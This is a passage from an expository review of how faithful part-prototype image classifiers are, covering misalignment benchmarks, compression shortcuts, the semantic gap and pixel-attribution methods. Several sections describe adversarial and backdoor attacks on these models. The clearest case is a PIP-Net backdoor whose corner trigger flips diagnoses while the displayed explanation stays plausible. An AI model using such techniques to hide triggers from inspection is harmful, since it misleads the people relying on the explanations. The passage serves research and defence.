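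Chen and colleagues draw their box around the top 5%, so the benchmark protects a larger area than their software shows to users. Other researchers have attacked part-prototype networks with noise and image compression, but those attacks concern what counts as similar, not where the evidence is.

Four measures summarise the damage:

- The similarity drop is the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity falls.
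- The box change is 100 minus the percentage overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap means the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
- The rank change is how many more prototypes from other classes now have a higher similarity than the attacked prototype.
- The accuracy change is the difference in classification accuracy between the original and altered photographs.

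Sacha and colleagues trained four designs on CUB-200-2011 with a ResNet34 backbone and averaged the results over three training runs. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with TesNet, which measures similarity by projecting a cell's vector onto the prototype, and ProtoPool, which lets classes share prototypes.

| Model | Similarity drop | Box change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
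|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0 | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0 | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8 | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7 | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

All four depend on pixels outside the box. For ProtoPNet, a similarity of 4 would typically fall to about 3.05 without any change to the patch that supposedly explains it. Sliding a 71 by 71 box about 10 pixels sideways would produce the average box change of 24.0, but so could a few boxes jumping across the photograph while many barely moved.

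The drop in similarity is the most direct evidence of misalignment, because it is measured on the prototype whose box the benchmark protected. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because a class score also depends on other prototypes, whose boxes may lie in the area the attack can alter. If ProtoPNet recognises a woodpecker partly by a wing prototype, altering the wing while protecting the head could change the predicted class even if both boxes were accurate.

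TesNet looks about seven times better than ProtoPNet on the similarity drop, but the gap is much narrower on the other measures. Its box change is two thirds of ProtoPNet's, and its accuracy falls by 5.8 points, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. When Sacha and colleagues removed the training terms specific to TesNet, its similarity drop stayed low, at 1.6% to 2.2%. They suggest that TesNet's similarity function is mainly responsible for the low drop.

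That function may make TesNet's cells less dependent on distant pixels, or the same dependence may just produce a smaller percentage drop. ProtoPNet's logarithm is very steep for close matches. If ε is negligible in its formula, raising the squared distance from 0.0015 to 0.007 lowers the similarity from about 6.5 to 5.0, a 24% drop, although both distances are tiny. Percentage drops are therefore safer for comparing versions of one model than for comparing models with different similarity functions.

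### Dependence and the usual size of a contribution

A successful attack proves that the score depends on pixels outside the box. It doesn't prove that those pixels contributed 23.7% of the score in the original photograph, because the attack searches for the most damaging combination of changes, which ordinary variation is very unlikely to produce.

Suppose a similarity depends on 45,000 pixels outside the box, each with a weight of either +0.0001 or −0.0001, and each pixel can change by at most 0.4. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the harmful direction for every pixel:

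45,000 × 0.0001 × 0.4 = 1.8

If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.4 at random, most of the effects would cancel out. The typical change would be:

√45,000 × 0.0001 × 0.4 ≈ 0.008

The attack is about 200 times as effective as random noise of the same size. A network like this would fail the benchmark badly, but a user would rarely see the background make a difference.

The result can also understate the problem. The search may miss the worst alteration, so the measured drop is only a lower bound on the misalignment that Sacha and colleagues define. The limit on the total change also excludes some natural differences between photographs. For example, replacing a forest with open water changes many pixels by large amounts, so a network could resist the attack but still respond to the new background.

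A researcher could measure how much the background usually contributes by swapping backgrounds and recording the average change in similarity, or estimate its share for a particular photograph with a pixel attribution such as Wolf and colleagues' Shapley maps. The attack tests the stricter claim that the rest of the photograph is irrelevant to the match, and shows that users cannot assume this for any of the four models.

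### Training the network to rely on the box

Carmichael and colleagues deal with the problem by building networks with smaller receptive fields. Sacha and colleagues keep the backbone but change its training.

The first is an alignment loss, for which the network processes each training image twice. After the first pass, the software picks a random prototype of the correct class, enlarges its similarity map and blacks out all pixels outside the top 10% of values. The network then processes the masked image, and the loss is the difference between the two similarity maps:

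alignment loss = ‖s − s̄‖₂

Here s is the prototype's map for the full image and s̄ is its map for the masked image. If the similarities depend on the blacked-out pixels, the maps differ and the loss is high. Sacha and colleagues multiply the loss by a weight and add it to the usual training objective. They tried weights from 0.1 to 10. The second pass makes training take about 40% longer.

The other change is masking augmentation, which adds almost no training time. Half of the training images get between one and six random rectangles, with sides between 10% and 50% of the image's width and height. The software fills each rectangle with grey or random noise, or adds noise to the existing pixels. It ignores the similarity maps when placing the rectangles, so the network has to learn to handle images with any part missing.

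The results for ProtoPNet on bird photographs, with a weight of 10 wherever the alignment loss was used, were:

| Training | Similarity drop | Box change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.7% | 24.0 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Alignment loss only | 2.9% | 18.3 | about 73.3% | 66.5% |
| Masking only | 5.0% | 16.7 | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Both | 1.7% | 8.5 | 76.5% | 74.0% |

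All four versions have the same backbone and therefore the same receptive field. The receptive field determines which pixels could matter, but training strongly affects how much they do. This supports the defender's view that a trained network can keep rough locality, although the 23.7% drop was in the original ProtoPNet.

Masking alone removed most of the drop and raised accuracy by about two points. Adding the alignment loss erased that gain but halved the change in the box. The combined version is as accurate as the original ProtoPNet on unaltered photographs and much more stable under attack. Some of this success may be specific to the benchmark, because the loss trains the network to ignore changes outside the same top 10% of values that the attack uses to draw its box. However, the attack alters the pixels differently, so the network wasn't trained on the test itself.

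The pattern was different for car photographs. Masking alone left ProtoPNet's similarity drop almost unchanged, at 28.3% compared with 28.4%. The alignment loss alone cut the drop to 1.7%, but the attack still lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, about as much as before, so protecting the match with one prototype evidently doesn't protect the classification as a whole. Only the two together improved both measures, with a similarity drop of 1.3% and an accuracy loss of 1.4 points.

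The remedy also did little for ProtoPool, whose best version still had a box change of 30.0 and a similarity drop of 8.4%. Changing the backbone made more difference for ProtoPNet. With VGG16 instead of ResNet34, and without the new training, its similarity drop on birds was 7.0%. Sacha and colleagues think VGG's narrower receptive field is the likely reason. However, this version was also less accurate, at 71.0% before the attack.

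### Later models on the same benchmark

Vision transformers seem to be a harder case. They divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each, but attention mixes information from all the patches into each vector. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduces ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer. Its display needs no enlargement, because each vector has a corresponding patch. The box around that patch has exact edges, but the vector may contain information from outside it.

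On the benchmark, ProtoViT had a similarity drop of 2.92% and a box change of 21.68, and its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.8%. It lost less accuracy than any of the four convolutional models in their original form, even though each of its vectors can contain information from the entire image. According to the paper, misalignment can still occur in ProtoViT, and what a prototype has learned may be difficult to show in a local patch.

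*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller drop. Its model keeps a pretrained backbone fixed and compares the backbone's vectors with a learned set of reference vectors. (Both papers misprint the earlier results, giving ProtoPNet's similarity drop, rank change and accuracy in ProtoTree's row.) The comparison in *ProtoQuant* also shows that a model's decisions can be very unstable even when its matches and boxes are stable. InfoDisent, another prototype model, had a similarity drop of only 0.11% and its box hardly moved, but its accuracy fell from 83.66% to 67.21%, the largest loss in the table.

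In ProtoQuant's transformer version, by contrast, the attack lowered similarity by 0.07% and accuracy by 0.35 points, but the box change was 20.30, close to that of the original ProtoPNet. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the inaccuracy of current methods for displaying prototypes. That is plausible, because the benchmark's box depends on which values are in the top 10% of the map, while the score depends only on the highest value. Small changes among the lower values can therefore change the box even when the match has barely changed.

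## Does the model see the resemblance that a person sees?

Even if the box is in the right place and the woodpecker's head did produce the match with a head in a training photograph, the user still has to work out what the two heads have in common. They might share a red crown, a long bill or a striped pattern. The network may have used any of these, or some trace in the image file that nobody can see.

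ProtoPNet's training objective doesn't account for how patches look to people, so two patches can be close in feature space but look different to a person, or look alike but be far apart. Researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. A person also can't tell from the photograph attached to a prototype which of its properties the vector encodes.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that patch explanations are interpretable only if ProtoPNet gives two patches a high similarity exactly when a person would find them similar. A person can explain a judgement by pointing at two similar things only if the listener finds them similar for the same reasons.

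A person and a network can agree about which patches are similar for different reasons. If every red-crowned head in a collection also had a long bill, a network that relied on the bill and a person who relied on the crown would agree about every pair. Altering an image can change one cue without the other, so most of the evidence on how the network's reasons differ from a person's comes from altered photographs.

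### A head prototype on a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested whether a high similarity implies a visible likeness. They trained ProtoPNets with three different backbones on the CUB-200-2011 birds. They then took a photograph in which a prototype had matched a sensible place and searched for noise that would move the match somewhere else, by maximising:

average similarity in the target cells − average similarity in the original cells

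The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range, which is too little for people to notice. It altered the patches involved in the match, unlike the attack that Sacha and colleagues used to measure spatial misalignment.

In one example, a head prototype correctly matched a bird's head before the change. Afterwards, its best match was the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the head had received. Hoffmann and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified correctly both before and after the change, so a user could not have detected the mismatch from the predicted species.

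They also tested the attack on 200 randomly chosen photographs, targeting the five best-matching prototypes for each. The attack moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The success rate for individual prototypes may be lower, since the attack had five chances per photograph.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with noise designed to mislead it, cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%, a loss few developers would accept in a bird classifier.

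### Compression as a hidden clue

The other experiment tested whether patches that look alike get similar scores. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, to the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the photographs of the other 100 unchanged. A developer could accidentally create the same pattern by collecting the images of different classes from different sources.

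The matches looked sensible on compressed test photographs. But when the network received the uncompressed version of the same photograph, the similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply. The top-ranked prototypes also changed, so the network hadn't just lowered all its scores in proportion.

The accuracy figures show how much the networks relied on compression:

| Backbone | Half the species compressed in training: tested with the same compression | Same model: tested on uncompressed photographs | Random compression in training: tested with half the species compressed | Same model: tested on uncompressed photographs |
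|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Ordinary ProtoPNets with these backbones reached 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%, so the compression made the task easier by indicating which half of the species to consider. A user would have seen a correct answer and a bird's head beside a similar head, with no sign that compression had helped.

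The last two columns show the effect of retraining. Each training image had a 50% chance of being compressed, so compression was no longer a reliable clue to the species. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs recovered to within two points of the ordinary networks. The similarities of the top prototypes also became much less erratic, although compression still affected them somewhat. This method reduces accuracy far less than adversarial training does, but a developer can use it only after suspecting that the network relies on a particular clue.

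### Changing one property at a time

A more direct way to find out what a match consists of is to change one visible property and see whether the similarity falls. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did this for five properties. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or the contrast, warped the image to disturb its shapes, or smoothed away fine texture. The importance of a property is:

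importance = similarity with the original image − similarity with the changed image

The comparison uses the same location in both images. If a similarity of 4.0 falls to 3.9 after the hue change and to 2.5 after the warp, hue has an importance of 0.1 and shape 1.5.

To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these scores over the training images, giving more weight to images that are more similar to the prototype. Otherwise, the many images that don't contain the feature would make every property look unimportant.

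They applied the method to a ProtoPNet trained on birds. Many of the results agreed with what a viewer would guess, but some prototypes were misleading:

- A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a patch of a different colour from another species. Texture, contrast and shape were important and hue was not, so the match probably came from the spots.
- A patch showing red webbed feet responded mainly to hue. Its closest matches in other species had red feet, but not necessarily webbed ones.
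- A patch showing a red eye depended little on hue. It also matched black-eyed birds, apparently because of the dark and light stripes around the eye.

Some prototypes that looked the same to a person also responded to different properties. Of four white pelican prototypes, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. A single prototype could match different photographs for different reasons. These failures matter more for everyday use than the stomach example, because nobody had tampered with the photographs being matched.

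The importance scores cover only the five chosen properties, and smoothing the texture can slightly alter the shape. Nauta and colleagues tuned the image changes so that each one moved the feature vectors by the same average distance. A network very sensitive to colour would therefore get a milder colour change, which makes the scores better for comparing prototypes than for ranking hue against texture across the whole network. Their statistical check is also doubtful. They take a t-test as confirmation that scores from training and test images don't differ, but report p-values far below 0.001, which would normally indicate a difference.

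*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) offers a simpler remedy by showing several training patches for each prototype. If the patches are all the same shade of blue, the user can guess that colour matters. This only helps when the shared property is visible, so it wouldn't expose a prototype that responds to compression.

### Training on two views of one patch

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, attributes the semantic gap mainly to how earlier networks learn prototypes. ProtoPNet's training encourages images of the same class to match the same prototypes, even if they have nothing visible in common.

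Their example uses clip-art scenes with two classes. Scenes in the first class contain a sun or a dog, and scenes in the second contain neither. A person would want one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. But if training rewards the network for using the same prototype for all images of a class, it could learn a single prototype that responds to both. The network would then classify every scene correctly, but its explanations would present a dog as similar to a sun.

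PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels. Each prototype is one of the backbone's output channels rather than a stored vector. For every cell of the feature grid, the network outputs one number per prototype, and these numbers add up to 1, like probabilities. The training procedure makes two altered views of each image, using changes that leave it recognisable to a person, and compares the outputs z′ and z″ for the same patch:

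alignment loss = −average over cells of log(z′ · z″)

With three prototypes, two outputs of (1, 0, 0) have a dot product of 1 and a loss of 0. Two outputs of (0.5, 0.5, 0) also agree with each other, but their dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is therefore lowest when both views are assigned to the same single prototype. A network could minimize it by assigning every patch to one prototype, so a second loss requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of images. Both losses still apply during the classification training that follows. The last layer can then connect the sun and dog prototypes to the same class without merging them.

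To check the result, Nauta and colleagues measured purity. They took the ten best-matching patches for each prototype and calculated how often the same annotated body part was in the patch. The averages on test photographs of birds were:

| Model | ResNet backbone | ConvNeXt backbone |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.14 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 | – |
| PIP-Net before classification training | 0.29 | 0.60 |
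| PIP-Net after classification training | 0.65 | 0.93 |

PIP-Net clearly improves on ProtoPNet, but its two-view training doesn't explain all of the improvement. On a ResNet, its prototypes were less pure than ProtoPNet's until training included class labels, and switching to ConvNeXt raised the final purity by more than switching from ProtoPNet to PIP-Net did.

The two views also teach the network to disregard only the changes that the developer chose. Nauta and Seifert point out that these could include noise and compression, which would address the failures that Hoffmann and colleagues found. The network can still use any clue that survives in both views, whether or not a person can see it. According to *Personalized Interpretability*, users also frequently encounter PIP-Net prototypes that lack conceptual clarity.

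### Landing on the same body part

In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed two scores that use the body-part annotations in CUB-200-2011. For each prototype and photograph, they draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around the highest point of the enlarged similarity map and list which of the 15 annotated parts are inside it.

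The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least 80% of the test photographs of the prototype's species. With 30 photographs, a prototype counts as consistent if its box contains the beak in 25 of them. If the box contains the beak in only 23, the prototype is inconsistent unless the box contains some other part in at least 24.

The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the list of parts in the box stays exactly the same after random noise is added to the photographs. This percentage is averaged over all prototypes.

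| Model (ResNet34) | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3% |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0% |

Across five backbones, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6%, so at least two thirds of its prototypes failed to represent one body part reliably. The low stability scores are weaker evidence against ProtoPNet, because a box counts as unstable even if it shifts by only a few pixels and loses one annotated point.

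Later researchers have adopted both scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports improvements of up to 9.4% in consistency and 23.7% in stability over earlier designs. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts the scores to FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset with precise part annotations.

However, both scores measure only which part is in the box, and they rely on the enlarged map to place the box. The prototype with the red eye could land on the eye in every photograph and get a perfect score even if users wrongly concluded that it responded to red. A head prototype that partly relied on compression could score just as well. The scores can also be too harsh. Nauta and Seifert note that a prototype may represent a colour or texture instead of a part. A prototype for bright blue would fail if it landed on the wing of one bird and the head of another.

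Huang and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally had higher scores. They reason that a network that compares a head with a stomach will make mistakes. That may be true of gross mismatches, but high accuracy doesn't show what a match is based on, since the hidden compression clue made ProtoPNet more accurate.

### Recognising birds by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how closely a prototype's picture is tied to its role in the classifier. They trained ProtoViT, a transformer-based network, to recognise birds. They then replaced each bird prototype's vectors with the most similar patch vectors from a collection of car photographs and fine-tuned the model.

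| Backbone | Bird prototypes | Car photographs used for projection during training | Closest car patches substituted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

With the better substitution method, the two larger models, DeiT-Small and CaiT, were only 2.5 and 1.5 points less accurate than with bird prototypes. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest, lost 6.7 points. But the explanations now compared birds with cars. In DeiT-Small, a least auklet's eye matched a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4, and black wings matched black car doors. Baniecki and Biecek warn that viewers tend to look for a likeness and find one, even in pairs like these.

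The experiment shows that good accuracy is no evidence that the displayed pictures make sense. It doesn't show that an ordinary ProtoViT compares birds with cars, because the researchers deliberately replaced the model's prototypes. The last layer may partly explain the accuracy. With 2,000 similarities to combine, it can learn useful weights even if many of the comparisons are strange. Baniecki and Biecek say that further work needs to separate the influence of the similarities from that of the weights.

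PIP-Net has no projection step, so the attack on it used a backdoor instead. A backdoor is a hidden rule trained into a model so that a small mark, the trigger, changes its prediction. The images were photographs of skin lesions, which the model labelled benign or malignant, and X-rays of normal and abnormal bones. The trigger was one of four small patterns in a random corner of the image.

In the first version, training also pushed the model to keep the same prototype assignments with the trigger as without it. The trigger changed the prediction in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset and backbone. The second version let the explanation change so that it could show convincing evidence for the wrong answer, and it succeeded in 78% to 97% of cases. Accuracy on normal images fell by 0 to 6.4 points.

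In one successful attack, only one prototype was added to the explanation. It looked plausible, and no box highlighted the trigger. PIP-Net's class score is still a weighted sum of prototype scores, so the sum could be correct even though the pictures didn't show the cause. Inspecting all the prototypes in advance wouldn't necessarily reveal the backdoor either, because the photographs used to display them contain no triggers.

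Baniecki and Biecek also failed to reproduce PIP-Net's reported ability to reject unfamiliar images. In the original tests, a model trained on pets accepted 12.9% of bird photographs as familiar. Their medical models accepted about 65%.

### Do all deep networks have this weakness?

A defender of prototypes can reply that all deep networks are vulnerable to such attacks. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that adversarial and compression noise are known weaknesses of neural networks, and they describe their paper as a call for caution rather than a rejection of prototypes. Such attacks also require someone to design the noise or interfere with training.

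This is a reasonable defence of the classifier but a weaker one of the explanation, because people use prototypes expecting to be able to check the reasoning. In the stomach experiment, the classification stayed correct and only the explanation became absurd. An ordinary network could be just as fragile, but its output wouldn't have included the claim that a stomach looked like a head.

The reply also doesn't cover the misleading prototypes that Nauta and colleagues found in unaltered photographs, or clues that enter a dataset by accident. Baniecki and Biecek note that medical images often contain incidental features that coincide with a diagnosis and can act as natural triggers.

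It is still an open question whether prototypes make a network more or less robust than a comparable black box. Nauta and Seifert call for that comparison. Baniecki and Biecek could not run the standard robustness benchmarks on PIP-Net or ProtoViT because those benchmarks use ImageNet, a large image collection, and neither model had a version trained on it.

The answer may depend on how the image is changed. Nauta and Seifert describe a study in which cropping or rotating a photograph made ProtoPNet match different prototypes, including some from other species, while ProtoTree's matches stayed the same. But in Huang and colleagues' test with random noise, ProtoTree was far less stable than ProtoPNet.

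## What do pixel-level attributions of a prototype show?

Between 15% and 20% of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection, carry the same photographer's watermark. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) trained a ProtoPNet on the collection and examined one of its horse prototypes. The enlarged similarity map highlighted the lower left corner of the prototype's training photograph, but that corner contained both grass and the watermark, so the map didn't show which had mattered. A pixel attribution of the same prototype had high values on parts of the watermark's lettering.

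Gautam and colleagues computed this attribution with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which passes a prototype's similarity score backwards through the backbone, layer by layer, to the pixels.

### From the similarity score to the pixels

PRP is an adaptation of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each unit's credit among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

credit passed from unit j to input i = (contribution of i to j / total input to j) × credit of j

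PRP starts by giving the entire similarity score to the best-matching cell and nothing to the other 48, because ProtoPNet uses only the best match. It then divides the cell's credit among the entries of its vector, of which there were 128 in these networks. Entries that are closer to the prototype get more:

share of entry c = γ_c / (sum of γ over all entries), with γ_c = 1 / (d_c + ε)

Here d_c is the squared difference between the cell and the prototype in entry c. Suppose a vector has only three entries, with squared differences of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The similarity is log(1.08 / 0.08), or about 2.60, and the entries' shares are about 1.53, 0.77 and 0.31.

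On the prototype's own training photograph, all the differences are zero, so every entry gets the same share. This step therefore does not show which entries make the prototype distinctive.

In the backbone, PRP assigns credit only to inputs that contribute positively. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, the basic rule gives them 150%, 50% and −100% of the unit's credit, while PRP gives them 75%, 25% and 0%. A separate rule for the first layer accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values.

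Every pixel in the cell's receptive field can get credit, so one match can produce several highlighted areas. In one map of a stop sign, PRP highlighted both a yellow square stuck on the sign and the letters "ST".

### A yellow square on the stop signs

In one experiment, Gautam and colleagues took traffic signs filmed from a moving car, grouped them into five classes, and added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training images. The resulting ProtoPNet recognised 100% of test stop signs with the square but 6.5% of those without it. The network clearly relied on the square, so an accurate explanation should show that reliance.

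None of the enlarged maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, though two seemed to include part of it. The researchers removed those two prototypes and retrained the last layer. They repeated the procedure with the square on half of the stop signs. In a third version, a backdoor attack, they put the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits, and the enlarged maps pointed to only one speed-limit prototype.

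| Square in the training images | Test stop signs | Original accuracy | Suspect prototypes removed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all stop signs | with square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| | without square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| On half of them | with square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | without square | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| On 15%, labelled as speed limits | with square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
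| | without square | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

In the first version, removing the two prototypes seemed to work, but retraining restored most of the accuracy on signs with the square, so the remaining prototypes must also have carried information about the square. In the backdoor version, removing the suspect prototype hardly helped.

The PRP maps fit these results much better. With the square on half of the stop signs, all ten stop-sign prototypes responded to it, seven of them strongly. In the backdoor version, nearly all the speed-limit prototypes responded to it. This is good evidence for PRP because the researchers knew what the clue was, and removing prototypes tests the network without using any map. This evidence confirms that many prototypes used the square, but not that PRP assigns the right relevance to each pixel.

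PRP also did better than the enlarged map on the relevance ordering test, which restores pixels to a random image in the order a map ranks them. This result held across 50 stop signs, both with and without the square. The test also showed that two prototypes had high similarity even to random noise.

Since deleting prototypes didn't remove the problem, Gautam and colleagues tried to clean the training data. They used each image's ten PRP maps, one per prototype, to automatically sort the affected class into images with and without the square. One clustering method was at least 97.4% accurate on all three datasets (the square on half of the stop signs, on 20% of them, and in the backdoor version). An earlier method that uses one relevance map per image reached 64.7%, 72.9% and 97.6%, respectively. These figures don't measure how well a network retrained on the cleaned images performs. *Demonstrating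 The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics* (2022) later applied PRP to medical images.

### What the backward rule can lose

PRP's rule for the backbone follows only positive contributions. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) show in *When Explanations Lie* that this tends to erase information from the layers nearest the output, which determine the final score.

The reason is that the rule repeatedly mixes credit using shares that are never negative. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its credit to the unit below it and 30% to the other. The starting point soon stops mattering:

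| Layers passed | All credit starts in unit 1 | All credit starts in unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.495 and 0.505 |

Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of such layers generally converge in this way. On a VGG-16 network, the rule produced almost the same map for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

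They tested class scores, not prototypes. PRP is partly protected because it starts from a single cell and credit spreads sideways only gradually in convolutional layers, so the map should keep some information about the cell's position. It is more likely to lose the difference between two prototypes that match the same cell. PRP distinguishes them only by how it divides credit among the vector's entries, and later mixing could erase that distinction. Their maps might then look alike even if one prototype responded to colour and the other to shape.

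The rule can also credit pixels that did not affect the score. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a way to add a layer to a network without changing its output. After this change, the positive-only rule moved nearly all the credit to image regions with no connection to the score.

Good results on perturbation tests, which cover up parts of the image, don't rule these problems out. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reports that methods in this family can produce readable maps that do well on such tests yet are insensitive to random changes in the network's parameters.

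### A deletion test with a random baseline

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) compared PRP with enlarged maps and with SmoothGrad times input, which averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the image and multiplies the average by the pixel values. Unlike PRP, SmoothGrad times input uses the network's actual gradients, which Sixt and colleagues exempt from their criticism.

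All three methods explained the similarity between a prototype and its best-matching cell. The researchers blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1%, up to 2% of the image, and recorded what fraction of that cell's similarity remained. They averaged this fraction over the steps, so a lower score is better. In a 224 by 224 image, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area one cell covers in the enlarged map. The researchers kept the deletions small to limit the effects of unnatural images and included a random map for comparison.

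The scores on test photographs were:

| Model and backbone | Images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad times input | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | birds, cropped | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | birds, cropped | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
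| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was hardly better than random at identifying the pixels that affect the similarity. On bird images, blacking out the pixels it ranked highest left 95% of the similarity on average. An equally small set of pixels chosen by PRP affected the similarity far more.

ProtoPNet's enlarged maps did much better on birds. They were clearly better than a random map and only moderately worse than PRP, which supports the view that trained networks keep some rough locality. Cropping also helped, because a bird that fills more of the image is harder to miss. Results varied widely across ProtoPNet's bird photographs, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.29 for the three methods, so PRP's better average doesn't mean it gave the better map for every bird.

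The scores are less suitable for comparing ProtoPNet with ProtoTree. When Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the PRP test to 10% of the image, ProtoPNet's similarity on prototypes' own photographs fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the image had been removed. With the same backbone, ProtoTree's similarity fell that far after about 7% had been removed. They think this suggests that ProtoTree's prototypes depend on larger areas, but the models' similarity formulas could also produce this pattern. ProtoTree computes similarity as e^(−d), where d is the squared distance. Starting from a perfect match, ProtoTree's similarity falls below a fifth of its maximum when d exceeds 1.61, while ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity does so when d exceeds about 0.19 (with ε at 0.0001, as in Gautam and colleagues' paper).

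ProtoPNet with VGG19 also needed about 7%, and the formula can't be the reason there. If this figure measures the area used, it seems to conflict with the suggestion by Sacha and colleagues that VGG's narrower receptive field protected it against changes outside the box. A simpler explanation for both results may be that these VGG networks react less to any change in the pixels.

### Bias that may not exist

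In the traffic-sign experiment, the enlarged maps hid a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that enlarged maps can also suggest a bias that may not exist. They took the 2% of pixels with the highest values in each map and counted the map as missing the bird if less than 5% of those pixels were on the bird.

| Model and backbone | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad times input | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
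| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |

These results are again for test photographs. A developer who relied on ProtoTree's own display would conclude that half of the matches were in the background, but with PRP, almost all of them involved the bird.

A map that highlights the bird is more plausible, but not necessarily more accurate. The deletion scores support PRP over ProtoTree's enlarged map, but the figure of 0.5% is doubtful because SmoothGrad times input, which also beat the enlarged map, gave a figure 29 times as high. Sixt and colleagues found that methods like PRP tend to highlight low-level image features, so PRP may highlight birds merely because their outlines and plumage contain many such features.

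Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped the photographs to the top 2% of pixels, so their method still produces a pair of patches for the user to compare. It also takes little compute. *Sanity checks and improvements*, the longer version of the paper, reports that PRP took about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies.

### Shapley values for a distance

Wolf and colleagues start from the axioms. Their method, ProtoPFaith, estimates each pixel's Shapley value for the distance between a prototype and its best-matching cell. They changed the network in two ways to do this.

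First, they dropped the logarithm. The class score becomes the negative weighted sum of the squared distances themselves:

score = −(sum over prototypes of weight × smallest squared distance)

With the distances and weights from the earlier two-woodpecker example, species A now scores −1.6 and species B −4.65. This gives A a probability of about 95%, up from 76% with the logarithm.

Second, they set every entry of the cell vectors below 0 to 0 and every entry above 1 to 1. Wolf and colleagues chose this step, known as ReLU1, because it makes distances comparable between networks, speeds up training and has a convenient formula for the calculation that follows.

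A negative Shapley value now counts in favour of a match. If the distance is 3.0 for the baseline image and 0.5 for the photograph, the pixels' Shapley values should add up to −2.5, because together the pixels reduced the cell's distance to the prototype by that amount.

### Averaging over images that nobody creates

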